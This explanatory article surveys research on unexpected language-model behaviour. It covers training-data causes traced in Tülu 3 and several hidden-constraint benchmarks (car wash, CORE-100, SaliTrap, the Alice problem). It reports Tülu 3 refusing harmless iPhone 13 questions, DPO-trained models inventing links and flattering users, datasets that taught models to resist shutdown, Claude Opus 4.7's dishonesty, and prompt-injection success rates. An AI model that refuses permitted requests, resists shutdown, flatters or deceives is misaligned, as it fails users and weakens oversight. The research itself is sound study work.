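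For each failure, one model describes the bad answer without seeing the rubric, and a second model that sees the rubric picks the descriptions that best account for the failure. The researchers split the job because a single model that knew the rubric tended to restate the complaint, writing things like "didn't follow instructions." The program then finds the 1,000 answer descriptions in the training data most similar to the chosen ones and counts how often each feature appears in the requests paired with those answers. The suspected cue is whichever feature of the failing request has the highest count.

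One user asked a model to explain mergesort, a method of sorting a list, in ten words or fewer and without code. The model wrote a long answer full of code. Of the 1,000 matches in the training data, 847 had requests that mentioned a programming concept, 312 mentioned Python and 3 were in Korean. The model had apparently learned to respond to the programming concept with code, regardless of the rest of the request.

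The count does not correct for how common a feature is in the whole dataset, so a feature found in most requests would get a high count for almost any behavior. A TURF result is best read as a lead, which a developer can check by changing the data and retraining the model.

### What Tülu 3 learned by accident

Tülu 3 sometimes answers a formally worded question about language by writing a program. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses come from one set of coding problems. TURF linked formal vocabulary to 831 of the 1,000 most similar code-heavy answers.

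Very small sets of examples can also have an effect. Only 220 of the about 940,000 examples in Tülu 3's training data tell the model who made it, yet it sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models. Tülu 3 also refuses harmless questions about the iPhone 13, which came out two years before the model's knowledge ends. The data include several examples in which the assistant declines to give technical details of that phone. Their purpose was presumably to discourage answers about confidential information, but the model learned to refuse questions that mention the phone's name.

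In other cases the training data were bad. In one example, a parent wants a child to enjoy reading, and the response is a story called "Alex's Literary Adventure." Tülu 3 learned this pattern and answers certain simple questions with fiction about 8% of the time.

Two of the cues lower the model's scores on reasoning problems. One is LaTeX, the markup that mathematicians use to type formulas. A mathematics set that makes up 6.8% of the fine-tuning data has LaTeX in 23% of its requests, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. In the same set, 65% of the answers use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when LaTeX in a request leads it to imitate these answers, it makes up the program's output.

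To test the connection, Murray and colleagues added LaTeX markup to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their content. Tülu 3's use of SymPy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the output it invented was often wrong. The habit survived even a later stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

The other cue is a style of question. Tülu 3's training data include exercises in extracting facts from a text, with phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:" and a request for a yes or no. The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in this style but did not ask for short answers. Tülu 3's answers still became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model with different training data, changed little in length or accuracy, so the rewriting had not made the questions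 much harder. Tülu 3's drop in accuracy probably came from its training.

### Who invented the lightning rod

The best-supported case began with an attempt to prevent a different failure. Chatbots often go along with a false assumption in a question, so Tülu 3's developers trained the model on CoCoNot, a set of about 11,000 requests meant to teach it to push back. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent. One asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the desired answer begins by saying that he didn't.

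Tülu 3 learned to reject true attributions as well as false ones. When the researchers asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model wrongly replied that Franklin "did not invent the lightning rod."

In those 250 examples, the answer to every question of the form "When did this person invent that thing?" is a denial. A model could get a low penalty by checking whether the person really was the inventor, or an equally low one by answering every question of that form with a denial, which takes no knowledge of history. Suppose the developers add 250 questions about real inventors, with normal answers. A model that goes only by the form then does best by giving each kind of answer a probability of one half. Its penalty on that choice is −log 0.5, or about 0.69 per question. A model that checks the facts can still get close to zero, so training with the extra examples favors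 checking the facts.

Murray and colleagues tested this by training models on different mixtures. Removing examples that rejected false attributions of inventions, or adding examples that accepted true ones, made the model less likely to reject true attributions. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false attributions, so the repair preserved the behavior the developers wanted.

They also removed the rest of the CoCoNot set, and the model then contradicted true statements less often in general. This suggests that the two sources of pushback had reinforced each other. A developer who examined only the 250 invention questions would have missed part of the cause.

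The model also denied fewer true inventions when the researchers placed other questions and answers before the invention question, even if those earlier answers were denials. They suspect that the model had learned the habit for short, standalone questions, and that a longer conversation looks less like the training examples. All their tests used single requests, so the results show little about such habits in long conversations or in agents' work.

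### What later training does to a learned cue

The retraining experiments stop after supervised fine-tuning, but a finished assistant goes through more stages. Ai2 also released versions of Tülu 3 from after fine-tuning, after direct preference optimization (DPO) and after reinforcement learning. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Murray and colleagues followed several learned habits through these stages, including a tendency to give very short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The habits generally persisted, but some grew stronger and others weaker, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which.

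Using a larger model did not solve the problem either. Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. All three learned the habits, though the smallest showed them most consistently.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points somewhat the other way. It describes an experiment in which a model about the size of o4-mini was trained on extra text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI before post-training. On tests unlike that training, further reinforcement learning affected the results more than which text the model had been trained on. The experiment concerned general good conduct and an earlier stage of training, so it does not directly contradict the Tülu 3 results. But leading models probably get much more reinforcement learning than Tülu 3 did, so the habits they learn in fine-tuning may fade more.

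Preference training can also create new cues. The GPT-4o update showed this with users' approval as the signal, and Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a general account of it. For a common form of the training, the best possible result is a model whose probability of giving answer y to request x is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Here π₀ is the model's probability before this stage, r is the reward, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behavior. The reward is a single number that combines everything raters tend to like. Suppose an answer with a web link scores 0.2 higher than an otherwise equal answer, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies its odds relative to the other answer by e², or about 7.4. If nobody checks whether the links work, a broken link raises the odds by the same amount.

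Something very similar happened in practice with Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs. *Predictive Data Debugging*, by Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, describes what models learned from it. After DPO, a model gave many more links when people asked for resources on sensitive topics, and nearly all of the links were invented. It began to praise users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics, but a general flattery test would have missed this because the model's overall level of flattery hardly changed. The data also made models more willing to answer dangerous requests framed as fiction.

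### Can developers find the causes in time?

Murray and colleagues find their results somewhat encouraging, because if strange behavior comes from identifiable patterns in the data, developers can in principle fix it by changing the data. They recommend treating an odd answer as information about the training set rather than as an isolated bug. The results on the invention questions support this view well, since removing the examples and balancing them both worked. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a similar success with another open model, OLMo 2 7B, which had started to comply with harmful requests during DPO. The researchers traced this behavior to particular training examples, and it became significantly less common after they removed those examples and retrained the model.

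In all these cases, however, the researchers already had a failure and could search the data for its source. They also chose which cases to present. Nobody has shown what share of everyday failures has a cause this simple, and the explanation for Haiku's sums is still a guess by analogy. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior, collected through automated searches of six recent open models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. Some patterns appeared in 1% of answers and others nearly every time. Chowdhury and colleagues do not yet have good explanations for the cases they highlight.

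Predicting a side effect before training is harder than tracing one afterwards. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in unrelated ways. The program proposed sets of about 150 requests and answers, trained a small model on each, and kept improving the sets that worked. It produced 6,575 sets covering eight behaviors. In one set, the examples are everyday questions with no sign of distress, but the trained model responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Of the 6,575 sets, 72% also affected all five other models the researchers tried.

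They then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the sets and pick the side effect from eight possibilities. The 21 who passed an attention check named a behavior that the set produced in 63% of trials. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many sets produced several of the behaviors. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% of trials, but this overstates its skill because it named the behavior that the set was built to produce in only 57%. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown," which two thirds of the sets happened to cause.

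These sets came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often ordinary data have hidden effects. The effects were often modest, and some did not appear when the researchers trained a model on the same set again. But they are a problem for any plan that relies on careful reading, because experts who read these sets did little better than chance. The pattern in the CoCoNot questions was easier to see, and someone who looked through them might have noticed that all the inventors were wrong.

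Goodfire passes the data through the model before training and records which internal features are more active for preferred answers than for rejected ones. The company reports that this predicts what DPO will strengthen or weaken with an R² of 0.9, so the predictions account for about 90% of the variation in what the model learns. Goodfire sells a product based on the method, so independent tests would be valuable.

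Bhalla and colleagues describe four ways to keep a model from learning an unwanted feature once a developer has found it. Developers can remove the examples that carry the feature, or subtract a penalty for it from the reward. They can alter the model's internal activity during training so that the feature is already present and the model has less to learn. Or they can add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behavior, so that the model ties the behavior to the instruction, and then leave the instruction out after training.

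To test the methods, the researchers rewrote 5% of the training examples to plant a trait such as overconfidence or, based on a real habit of some OpenAI models, talk of goblins. All four methods substantially reduced the planted traits, although removing individual words worked less well for diffuse traits. In real cases, the methods only partly reduced the invented links and did not fully remove the flattery about physics.

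Such a side effect occurred in a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, its training included a component on business skills and coping with hostile agents. Anthropic found that this component had contributed to the model's dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8's training. Ye and colleagues say that the effect came to light only after Opus 4.7 was in use, and that the data had looked ordinary.

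Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports large improvements in honesty, but the model did worse on some other tests. In a simulated vending-machine business, it finished the year with $2,992 at the highest effort setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. It was also more easily misled by malicious instructions hidden in material it read while coding. With extra reasoning on and no outside safeguards, single attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time, up from 2.3%. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks that dropping the training probably caused this sort of decline. That is plausible, though Anthropic changed other things between the two models, and Opus 4.8 resisted similar attacks in a browser better than its predecessor did. People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release also complained of "excessive argumentativeness on factual claims," which sounds much like Haiku's trouble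 with sums, although the cause may be different.

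## The car wash question and other problems with a hidden constraint

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 meters away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

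The car wash question has the same hidden constraint as Metz's repair shop example. The published studies measure how often models miss it, but they don't trace the error to particular training data the way Murray and colleagues did with the lightning rod.

### How many models get it right

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) asked 53 models the question for Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models through a single gateway. The models had no system prompt, and each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 of the 53 chose "drive." Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 15 were right at least once, including GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, and 33 were never right.

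A model that is right only 80% of the time still has about one chance in nine of answering correctly ten times in a row. Opper also has an interest in the result, since the article promotes the company's tools for giving models more context. But it published the prompt and the full data, so anyone can repeat the test.

Some of the right answers came with bad reasoning. On the single run, Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 meters. In the next ten runs it gave the same argument but answered "walk" each time.

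IBM scientist Chris Hay says in the company's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that the failing models are typically small ones or ones with "thinking" switched off, which answer without first writing out their reasoning. His description fits many but not all of the results. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right ten times out of ten, and GPT-5.2 was never right.

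The polling company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% said "drive," fewer than Wunderlich had expected. He notes that GPT-5 scored about the same, seven out of ten. But the human figure is the share of people who got it right on one try, while GPT-5's is the share of tries on which a single model got it right. Someone who realized that the car must come along would presumably give the same answer again.

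### Is the question ambiguous?

Many people online blamed the question for leaving out where the car is. The car might already be at the car wash, or the user might want to walk over first to look at the queue. A blog post called *The Car Wash Test* replies with the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation. If a speaker mentions nothing unusual, the listener should assume the usual case, which here is that the user has the car with them, it runs, and they want to wash it at the nearby car wash. A model could also ask what the user means, but Hay thinks that "would get annoying really quickly."

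The models' explanations don't suggest that they assumed a different situation. In Wunderlich's test, the usual reasons in the wrong answers were that 50 meters is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

Jo tested more directly whether missing information explains the failures. In one version of the prompt, Jo specified that the user was at home and that the user's car, a 2022 Honda Civic, was parked in the driveway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then recommended driving in 6 of 20 trials, compared with none of 20 without these details. Missing information may therefore explain some of the failures, but the model still usually got the answer wrong with the details included.

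Some evidence points the other way. For *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 141 candidate questions with hidden constraints and had people check them. They kept a question only if at least four of five raters agreed on each answer and the wording seemed natural enough, among other conditions. Their own car wash question failed the check even after a rewrite. The recorded reason doesn't specify which condition it failed, so the raters may have agreed on the answer. But disagreement would not be surprising. If each rater had a 71.5% chance of saying "drive," as in Rapidata's poll, at least four out of five would say it only 56% of the time.

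The question is therefore a reasonable example of an everyday failure but a rather weak test on its own. For this reason, Li and colleagues built two sets of other questions after looking closely at how distance affects the answer.

### What distance does to the answer

Li and colleagues studied seven open models: five from Alibaba's Qwen family, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Because anyone can read an open model's word probabilities, they didn't have to sample answers. They added the word "Final:" after each question and calculated

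s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A positive s favors walking, a negative s favors driving, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.7.

With the car wash 100 meters away, six of the seven models favored walking under all six wordings of the question. The researchers also asked about filling the tank at a gas station 50 meters away and replacing a flat tire at a shop 80 meters away. Across the three errands, the six models together were right on 9 of 108 prompts. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, was right on 16 of 18.

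They then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. The right answer for the car wash is "drive" at any distance. A model whose answer depended only on the need to bring the car would therefore have a flat curve, with s below zero throughout. For comparison, they also asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where the right answer depends on distance.

None of the seven models had a flat curve. In each of them, s fell with distance for the car wash in much the same way as for the coffee shop, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The need for the car mostly moved the whole curve down:

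s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ,

where d is the distance and δ averaged between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model.

For Qwen3-32B, s was 8.4 when the coffee was 10 meters away, or odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favor of walking. For a car wash at the same distance, s was 4.9, or about 130 to 1. The need for the car reduced the odds by a factor of more than 30, but the model still recommended walking. Among the distances tested, the model first favored driving at 5 kilometers for coffee and at 2 kilometers for the car wash.

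GPT-OSS-120B got the car wash question right because its initial preference for walking was weak. Its s was only 0.9 for coffee 10 meters away, so an average shift of −2.5 was enough to bring s below zero for the car wash at every distance. For the tire shop, the shift was only −0.5, and the model still favored walking at the shortest distances. In Wunderlich's test, which used a different format, it was right only once in ten tries.

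These curves describe models' immediate responses, since the method did not let them write out their reasoning before answering. Distance was also an unusually strong cue. In another experiment, the cue was a lower price at a shop that could not provide the service the user needed. Five of the six models tested chose the right shop at every price, although price affected their scores in much the same way with and without the constraint. The models' answers seem to depend on whether the constraint or the cue has the stronger effect.

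### Asking again with the constraint removed

GPT-OSS-120B's success illustrates a problem with scoring. A model might answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it tends to favor driving. One can test this by asking the same model whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. If it now recommends walking, its answer depends on the constraint. If it still recommends driving, it may have got the original question right by luck.

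Li and colleagues built a benchmark called CORE-100 on this idea. It has 100 scenarios, each in a version with a hidden constraint and a version without it. A small edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp" when the user has to carry the object, reverses the answer people prefer. In July 2026 the researchers tested ten models on both versions. Each model answered each version seven times, choosing between two options.

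In every scenario, one option respects the constraint. Let p_A be the probability that the model chooses this option when the constraint is present, and p_R the probability that it chooses the same option after the constraint has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R.

A model that always adapts its answer correctly has p_A = 1 and p_R = 0, so S = 1. A model that always says "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so S = 0, even though it gets every question with a constraint right.

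To compare S with ordinary accuracy, Li and colleagues average the model's accuracy on the two versions. Its accuracy without the constraint is 1 − p_R, so the balanced score is

B = ½[p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S)/2.

A test that contains only questions with a constraint reports p_A. The difference between that figure and the balanced score is

p_A − B = ½[p_R − (1 − p_A)].

Here p_R is how often the model applies a constraint that isn't there, and 1 − p_A is how often it misses a constraint that is there. The usual test therefore overstates the model's ability whenever the first error is more common than the second.

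Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00 and a p_R of 0.18. The usual test, which includes only questions with the constraint present, would give it a perfect score. Its selectivity is 0.82 and its balanced score is 0.91, so the usual test overstates its ability by 0.09. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it mostly chose the constraint-respecting option both with and without the constraint.

| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity S | Balanced score B |
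| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |

All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, so the usual test overstated how well every model did. The gap was largest for GPT-5.4, at 0.11. The ranking also changed, with Claude Opus 4.6 first by p_A but fourth by balanced score, behind DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

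DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model with higher selectivity than the human raters, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The human figure is somewhat too high because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep. New raters would probably disagree with the official answers more often.

The balanced score treats the two errors as equally bad, but for the user they often aren't. Someone who drives 50 meters to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while someone who walks to a car wash to wash their car has to go back for it. A company choosing a model for a product might reasonably care more about missed constraints. But p_A alone can't show whether a model's answer depends on the constraint.

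Automatic graders can make the opposite mistake. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a note explaining the constraint each scenario was about and had it grade a sample of answers. The grader applied the note even to versions without the constraint, where it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When it received only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it made no errors in 480 cases. A developer who used a grader with the note would wrongly conclude that the model over-applies constraints.

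### Which constraints models miss

Before CORE-100, the researchers wrote a broader benchmark of 500 prompts and ran it on 14 models, letting them answer in their own words. Of these prompts, 142 are basic scenarios with a hidden constraint. The models got 84.2% of these right on average, but accuracy varied a good deal by type of constraint. The table gives average accuracy on these scenarios, followed by the combined CORE-100 results for all ten models.

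| Type | Example of the constraint | Accuracy, 500-prompt benchmark | p_A, CORE-100 | p_R, CORE-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% | 72.9% | 18.8% |
| Procedural | The store must be open | 81.7% | 99.7% | 28.0% |
| Scope | The gas station must offer tire repair | 83.9% | 99.6% | 21.4% |
| Capability | A person on foot can't carry a sofa | 91.0% | 92.3% | 20.6% |
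| Validity | A car with a flat tire isn't fit to drive | 93.3% | 99.5% | 21.5% |

Presence constraints were the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models on the broader benchmark. Scores ranged widely, from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-OSS-120B, which had seemed very good at the car wash question, scored only 31.7%.

Models show the same weakness on CORE-100. One question is whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, and the ten models chose "drive" in only 46% of their answers. When the presence constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every question right, but GPT-5.4 got only 47% right. The models wrongly applied presence constraints about as often as they wrongly applied the others. They rarely miss most types of hidden constraint, so they don't ignore hidden constraints in general.

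The models also did better when the cue was weaker. The 500 prompts include 19 scenarios written in three versions, with the tempting detail strong, medium or weak. The car wash, for example, is 50 meters, a ten-minute walk or 2 miles away. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue. This agrees with the distance curves, and here the models were free to explain their answers.

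The broader benchmark is less useful for measuring over-application because most of its versions without the constraint differ from the originals in several ways at once. When Li and colleagues checked 100 pairs of original and altered versions, only 4 met the standard they later set for CORE-100.

### Prompts meant to fix the problem

A user who suspects that a model will miss a constraint can state it in the prompt, but a user who thinks to do this has usually worked out the answer already. In CORE-100, adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12, compared with adding an irrelevant clause of similar length. Stating the constraint made little difference for models that seldom missed it.

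Jo tried a more general remedy. InterviewMate, a program Jo had built to coach people during job interviews, answered "drive" when other chatbots answered "walk." Its system prompt included a template called STAR, which asks the model to describe the Situation, Task, Action and Result in that order. Jo tested parts of the prompt separately on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 trials for each combination.

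The model was never right without a system prompt, and telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference. When the STAR template was added to that role, the model was right in 17 of 20 trials (85%). Adding details about the user and the car raised this to 19, and further background material raised it to 20. Jo credits these last two additions with 10 and 5 percentage points, but with so few trials even the difference between 17 and 20 could easily be chance, unlike the jump from 0 to 17.

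Jo thinks the Task step is the main reason the model answers correctly. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, but in terms of getting the person there in the three failures. Each word a model writes affects the probabilities of the words after it, so a sentence about moving the car makes "drive" a more likely conclusion.

The remedy mostly failed inside a longer prompt. Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short STAR prompt, the model was right in all 100 trials of a final check. Jo then asked it the question with InterviewMate's full system prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines and still contained the template. It was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

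The full prompt also told the model to "lead with specifics" and keep most answers between 30 and 60 words. Jo argues that such instructions made the model state its conclusion before reasoning. In one manual test, the model began its reply with "Short answer: Walk," worked through the template, stated that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

That explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't test it by removing only the answer-first instructions. The full prompt also told the model to play a job candidate, which may have affected its answers. And the follow-up had no trials of Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so the perfect score may be due more to the newer model than to STAR. The experiment does show that a prompt that works in a short test can fail inside a real product.

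In both studies, Jo asked only about washing the car, so the results can't show whether the template helps a model respond to the constraint or just makes it say "drive" more often. Li and colleagues tested three similar prompts on both versions of the CORE-100 scenarios. The prompts told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps or resources. The last resembles STAR's Task step. They tried each prompt on GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1, for twelve comparisons.

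Only one of the twelve estimates showed a reliable improvement, with breaking down the goal raising DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041. Half were negative. Listing conditions left GPT-5.4's accuracy almost unchanged when the constraint was present but made the model apply absent constraints more often, so its selectivity fell by 0.044.

A further prompt, outside the twelve, told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable. This cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, almost entirely through over-application. Because p_A hardly changed, testing only constraint-present questions would not have shown this drop.

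An overall score can also rise while the score on the targeted prompts falls. On the 500-prompt benchmark, the instruction to list conditions raised the share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout got right ten times out of ten from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on the basic prompts with a hidden constraint, which the instruction was meant to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The overall gain came from other prompts, mainly those without the constraint. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of prompt on this benchmark, contrary to its result on CORE-100, and Li and colleagues can't say which difference between the benchmarks is responsible.

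These results are compatible with Jo's, because Sonnet 4.5 was not among the four models and most of those four had little room to improve on questions with a constraint. But the results mean that a rise from 0% to 85% on one question is weak evidence of better reasoning about constraints in general.

### Impossible tasks with plenty of numbers

The car wash question has one number that distracts from one constraint. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) uses requests that each contain about six numbers and a task that can't work. In one, a shopper plans to pay a supermarket with tokens from an amusement park and asks how much change to expect after a discount. In another, a worker wants to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take.

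The benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 such requests. To pass, a model had to point out the impossible premise and decline to do the calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve models, passing 54.8% of the time, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%.

Like SURF's percentages, these figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers tried many versions of each request on strong models and kept versions that produced failures. When a model spotted the problem too easily, a program rewrote the request to hide the problem better. Some requests are also unlikely in ordinary use, such as one in which a person plans to move sand in a funnel and gives their walking speed.

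The scoring is also strict. GLM-5.1 passed 27.1% of the time, but in another 44.0% of cases it recognized the impossibility early and then did the calculation anyway. Wu and colleagues count these answers as failures, but whether they fail the user depends on how clearly they warn that the plan won't work. In most of the remaining cases, the model never pointed out the problem or did so only after working through the numbers.

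The researchers argue that models usually know the relevant facts but fail to apply them. They took answers in which four models had recognized the problem but gone along with the request, then asked the models about the impossible premise by itself. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence for those cases, but it is less surprising because the models had already mentioned the problem. The experiment left out answers in which a model never objected, where a lack of knowledge would be more likely.

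Telling the model to check first whether the task was physically possible raised GLM-5.1's pass rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. Because every request in SaliTrap has an impossible premise, the benchmark cannot show whether the instruction also makes models reject workable plans. Pairing each request with a workable version, such as the same sand with a bucket in place of the funnel, would test this.

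DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on CORE-100 but came tenth of twelve on SaliTrap. One likely reason is that CORE-100 offers the right answer as one of two options, while SaliTrap asks for a plan or a sum, so the model has to interrupt the task to object.

### Later models

The car wash question has also served as a rough check on new releases. For *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks (2026) collected 89 answers from consumer chat products between March and May 2026. Each answer was the first reply in a new conversation, according to the project's methodology page, *The Carwash Test*. Horrocks's version of the question says only that the car is dirty and the car wash is 100 feet away, so the user's purpose is a little less clear than in the original.

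With thinking off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking, in the same words. With thinking on, all except GPT-5.4 recommended driving. The May runs came after OpenAI announced in April, as 9to5Google reported, that ChatGPT could now answer the car wash question. Inside Microsoft Copilot, GPT-5.2 answered correctly even with thinking off, though Horrocks had added an instruction there not to search the web or the user's files.

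Newer models were not always better. Mistral 3 was right in two of its three modes in March, but its replacement, Mistral Medium 3.5, was right in none of them in May. DeepSeek R1 improved. In April it reached the right answer in its written reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and switched to "walk," but in May it kept the right answer. Horrocks generally ran each setting once per date, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

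Opper has since polled newer models informally. In two of these polls, including *I want to wash my car*, GPT-5.5 recommended walking and Claude Opus 4.8 recommended driving. In another, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 also recommended driving.

Fable's answer correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash, and it called the question "a classic trick question." By then, thousands of online comments explained the answer, and models may have learned it from them. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, said the example no longer works for this reason, although GPT-5.5's answers suggest that not every model has learned it. Li and colleagues note that exposure to such comments may raise accuracy on questions with a constraint. A model that had only memorized "drive" would probably also recommend driving to the car wash for a gift card, but the polls didn't include that question.

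## Simple problems with small changes in wording or numbers

CORE-100 edits a question so that the right answer reverses. Other tests change details that shouldn't matter, such as the names, the numbers or the phrasing, and check whether accuracy changes. Someone who has a general method for a problem should do about equally well on every version. An early example of these tests, the GSM-Symbolic benchmark (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), turned 100 grade-school mathematics problems into templates and generated new versions from them.

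### The Alice problem

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, use a much simpler template. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because his sisters are Alice's sisters and Alice herself. There are four main variations:

| Variation | Alice's siblings, in order of mention | Correct answer |
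| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 |

The researchers added one of three instructions to each problem. The standard instruction was to solve the problem and give the answer in a set format. Another added that the model should think carefully and check its work, and the third allowed only the final answer. The researchers ran at least 30 trials for each combination of model, variation and instruction.

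The best-known result is now out of date. In 60 trials per variation, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was almost never right on variation 3 and almost always right on variation 4, whichever instruction it received. Its average of 48% does not show this difference. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%. The other models in the main comparison, all from 2024 or earlier, averaged below 40%, and many were close to zero.

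The usual wrong answer was M, which leaves Alice out. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reproduces one such answer to variation 3. The model correctly reasoned that Alice's sisters are also her brother's sisters, but concluded that he had four and added, "I've double-checked the reasoning and can't find any mistakes in the logic."

A model might fail because it can't add or doesn't understand family terms. To check this, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the family and changed the question:

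- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? The answer is N, and the model only has to understand the family.
- How many siblings does Alice have? The answer is N + M, which takes an addition.
- How many girls are there in total? The answer is M + 1, so the model has to count Alice as a girl.

Models that nearly always failed the original problem did well on all three controls, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The last control is the most informative because it has the same answer as the original. These models could evidently count Alice as a girl and add one, but they often failed to count her among her brother's sisters.

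### What could explain the swings

The swing in GPT-4's accuracy was far too large to be chance. If the true rate of right answers is p, the standard error over 60 trials is √(p(1 − p)/60), which is at most 6.5 percentage points. But the 60 trials repeat the same prompt, and four variations are too few to estimate how often new numbers would cause failures. Nezhurina and colleagues call the lack of diversity a key limitation.

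Ambiguous wording is not a good explanation either. Alice's brother could have half-sisters whom the problem doesn't mention, but that is equally possible in all four variations. The researchers also wrote a version about male and female friends that says they are all friends with each other and have no other friends. On that version, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus still did far better with some numbers than with others.

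The swings may, however, exaggerate the underlying difference. The researchers set temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each word piece, to 0.1, making answers much less random than at the usual value of 1. A temperature of T raises the odds between two options to the power 1/T. Suppose a model at temperature 1 would choose the right number 55% of the time in one variation and 45% in another. At 0.1, the odds of 1.22 to 1 become 1.22¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, so the first figure rises to 88% and the second falls to 12%. Real answers involve many such choices, so the effect doesn't follow this calculation exactly. The researchers also report that other settings gave the same main pattern.

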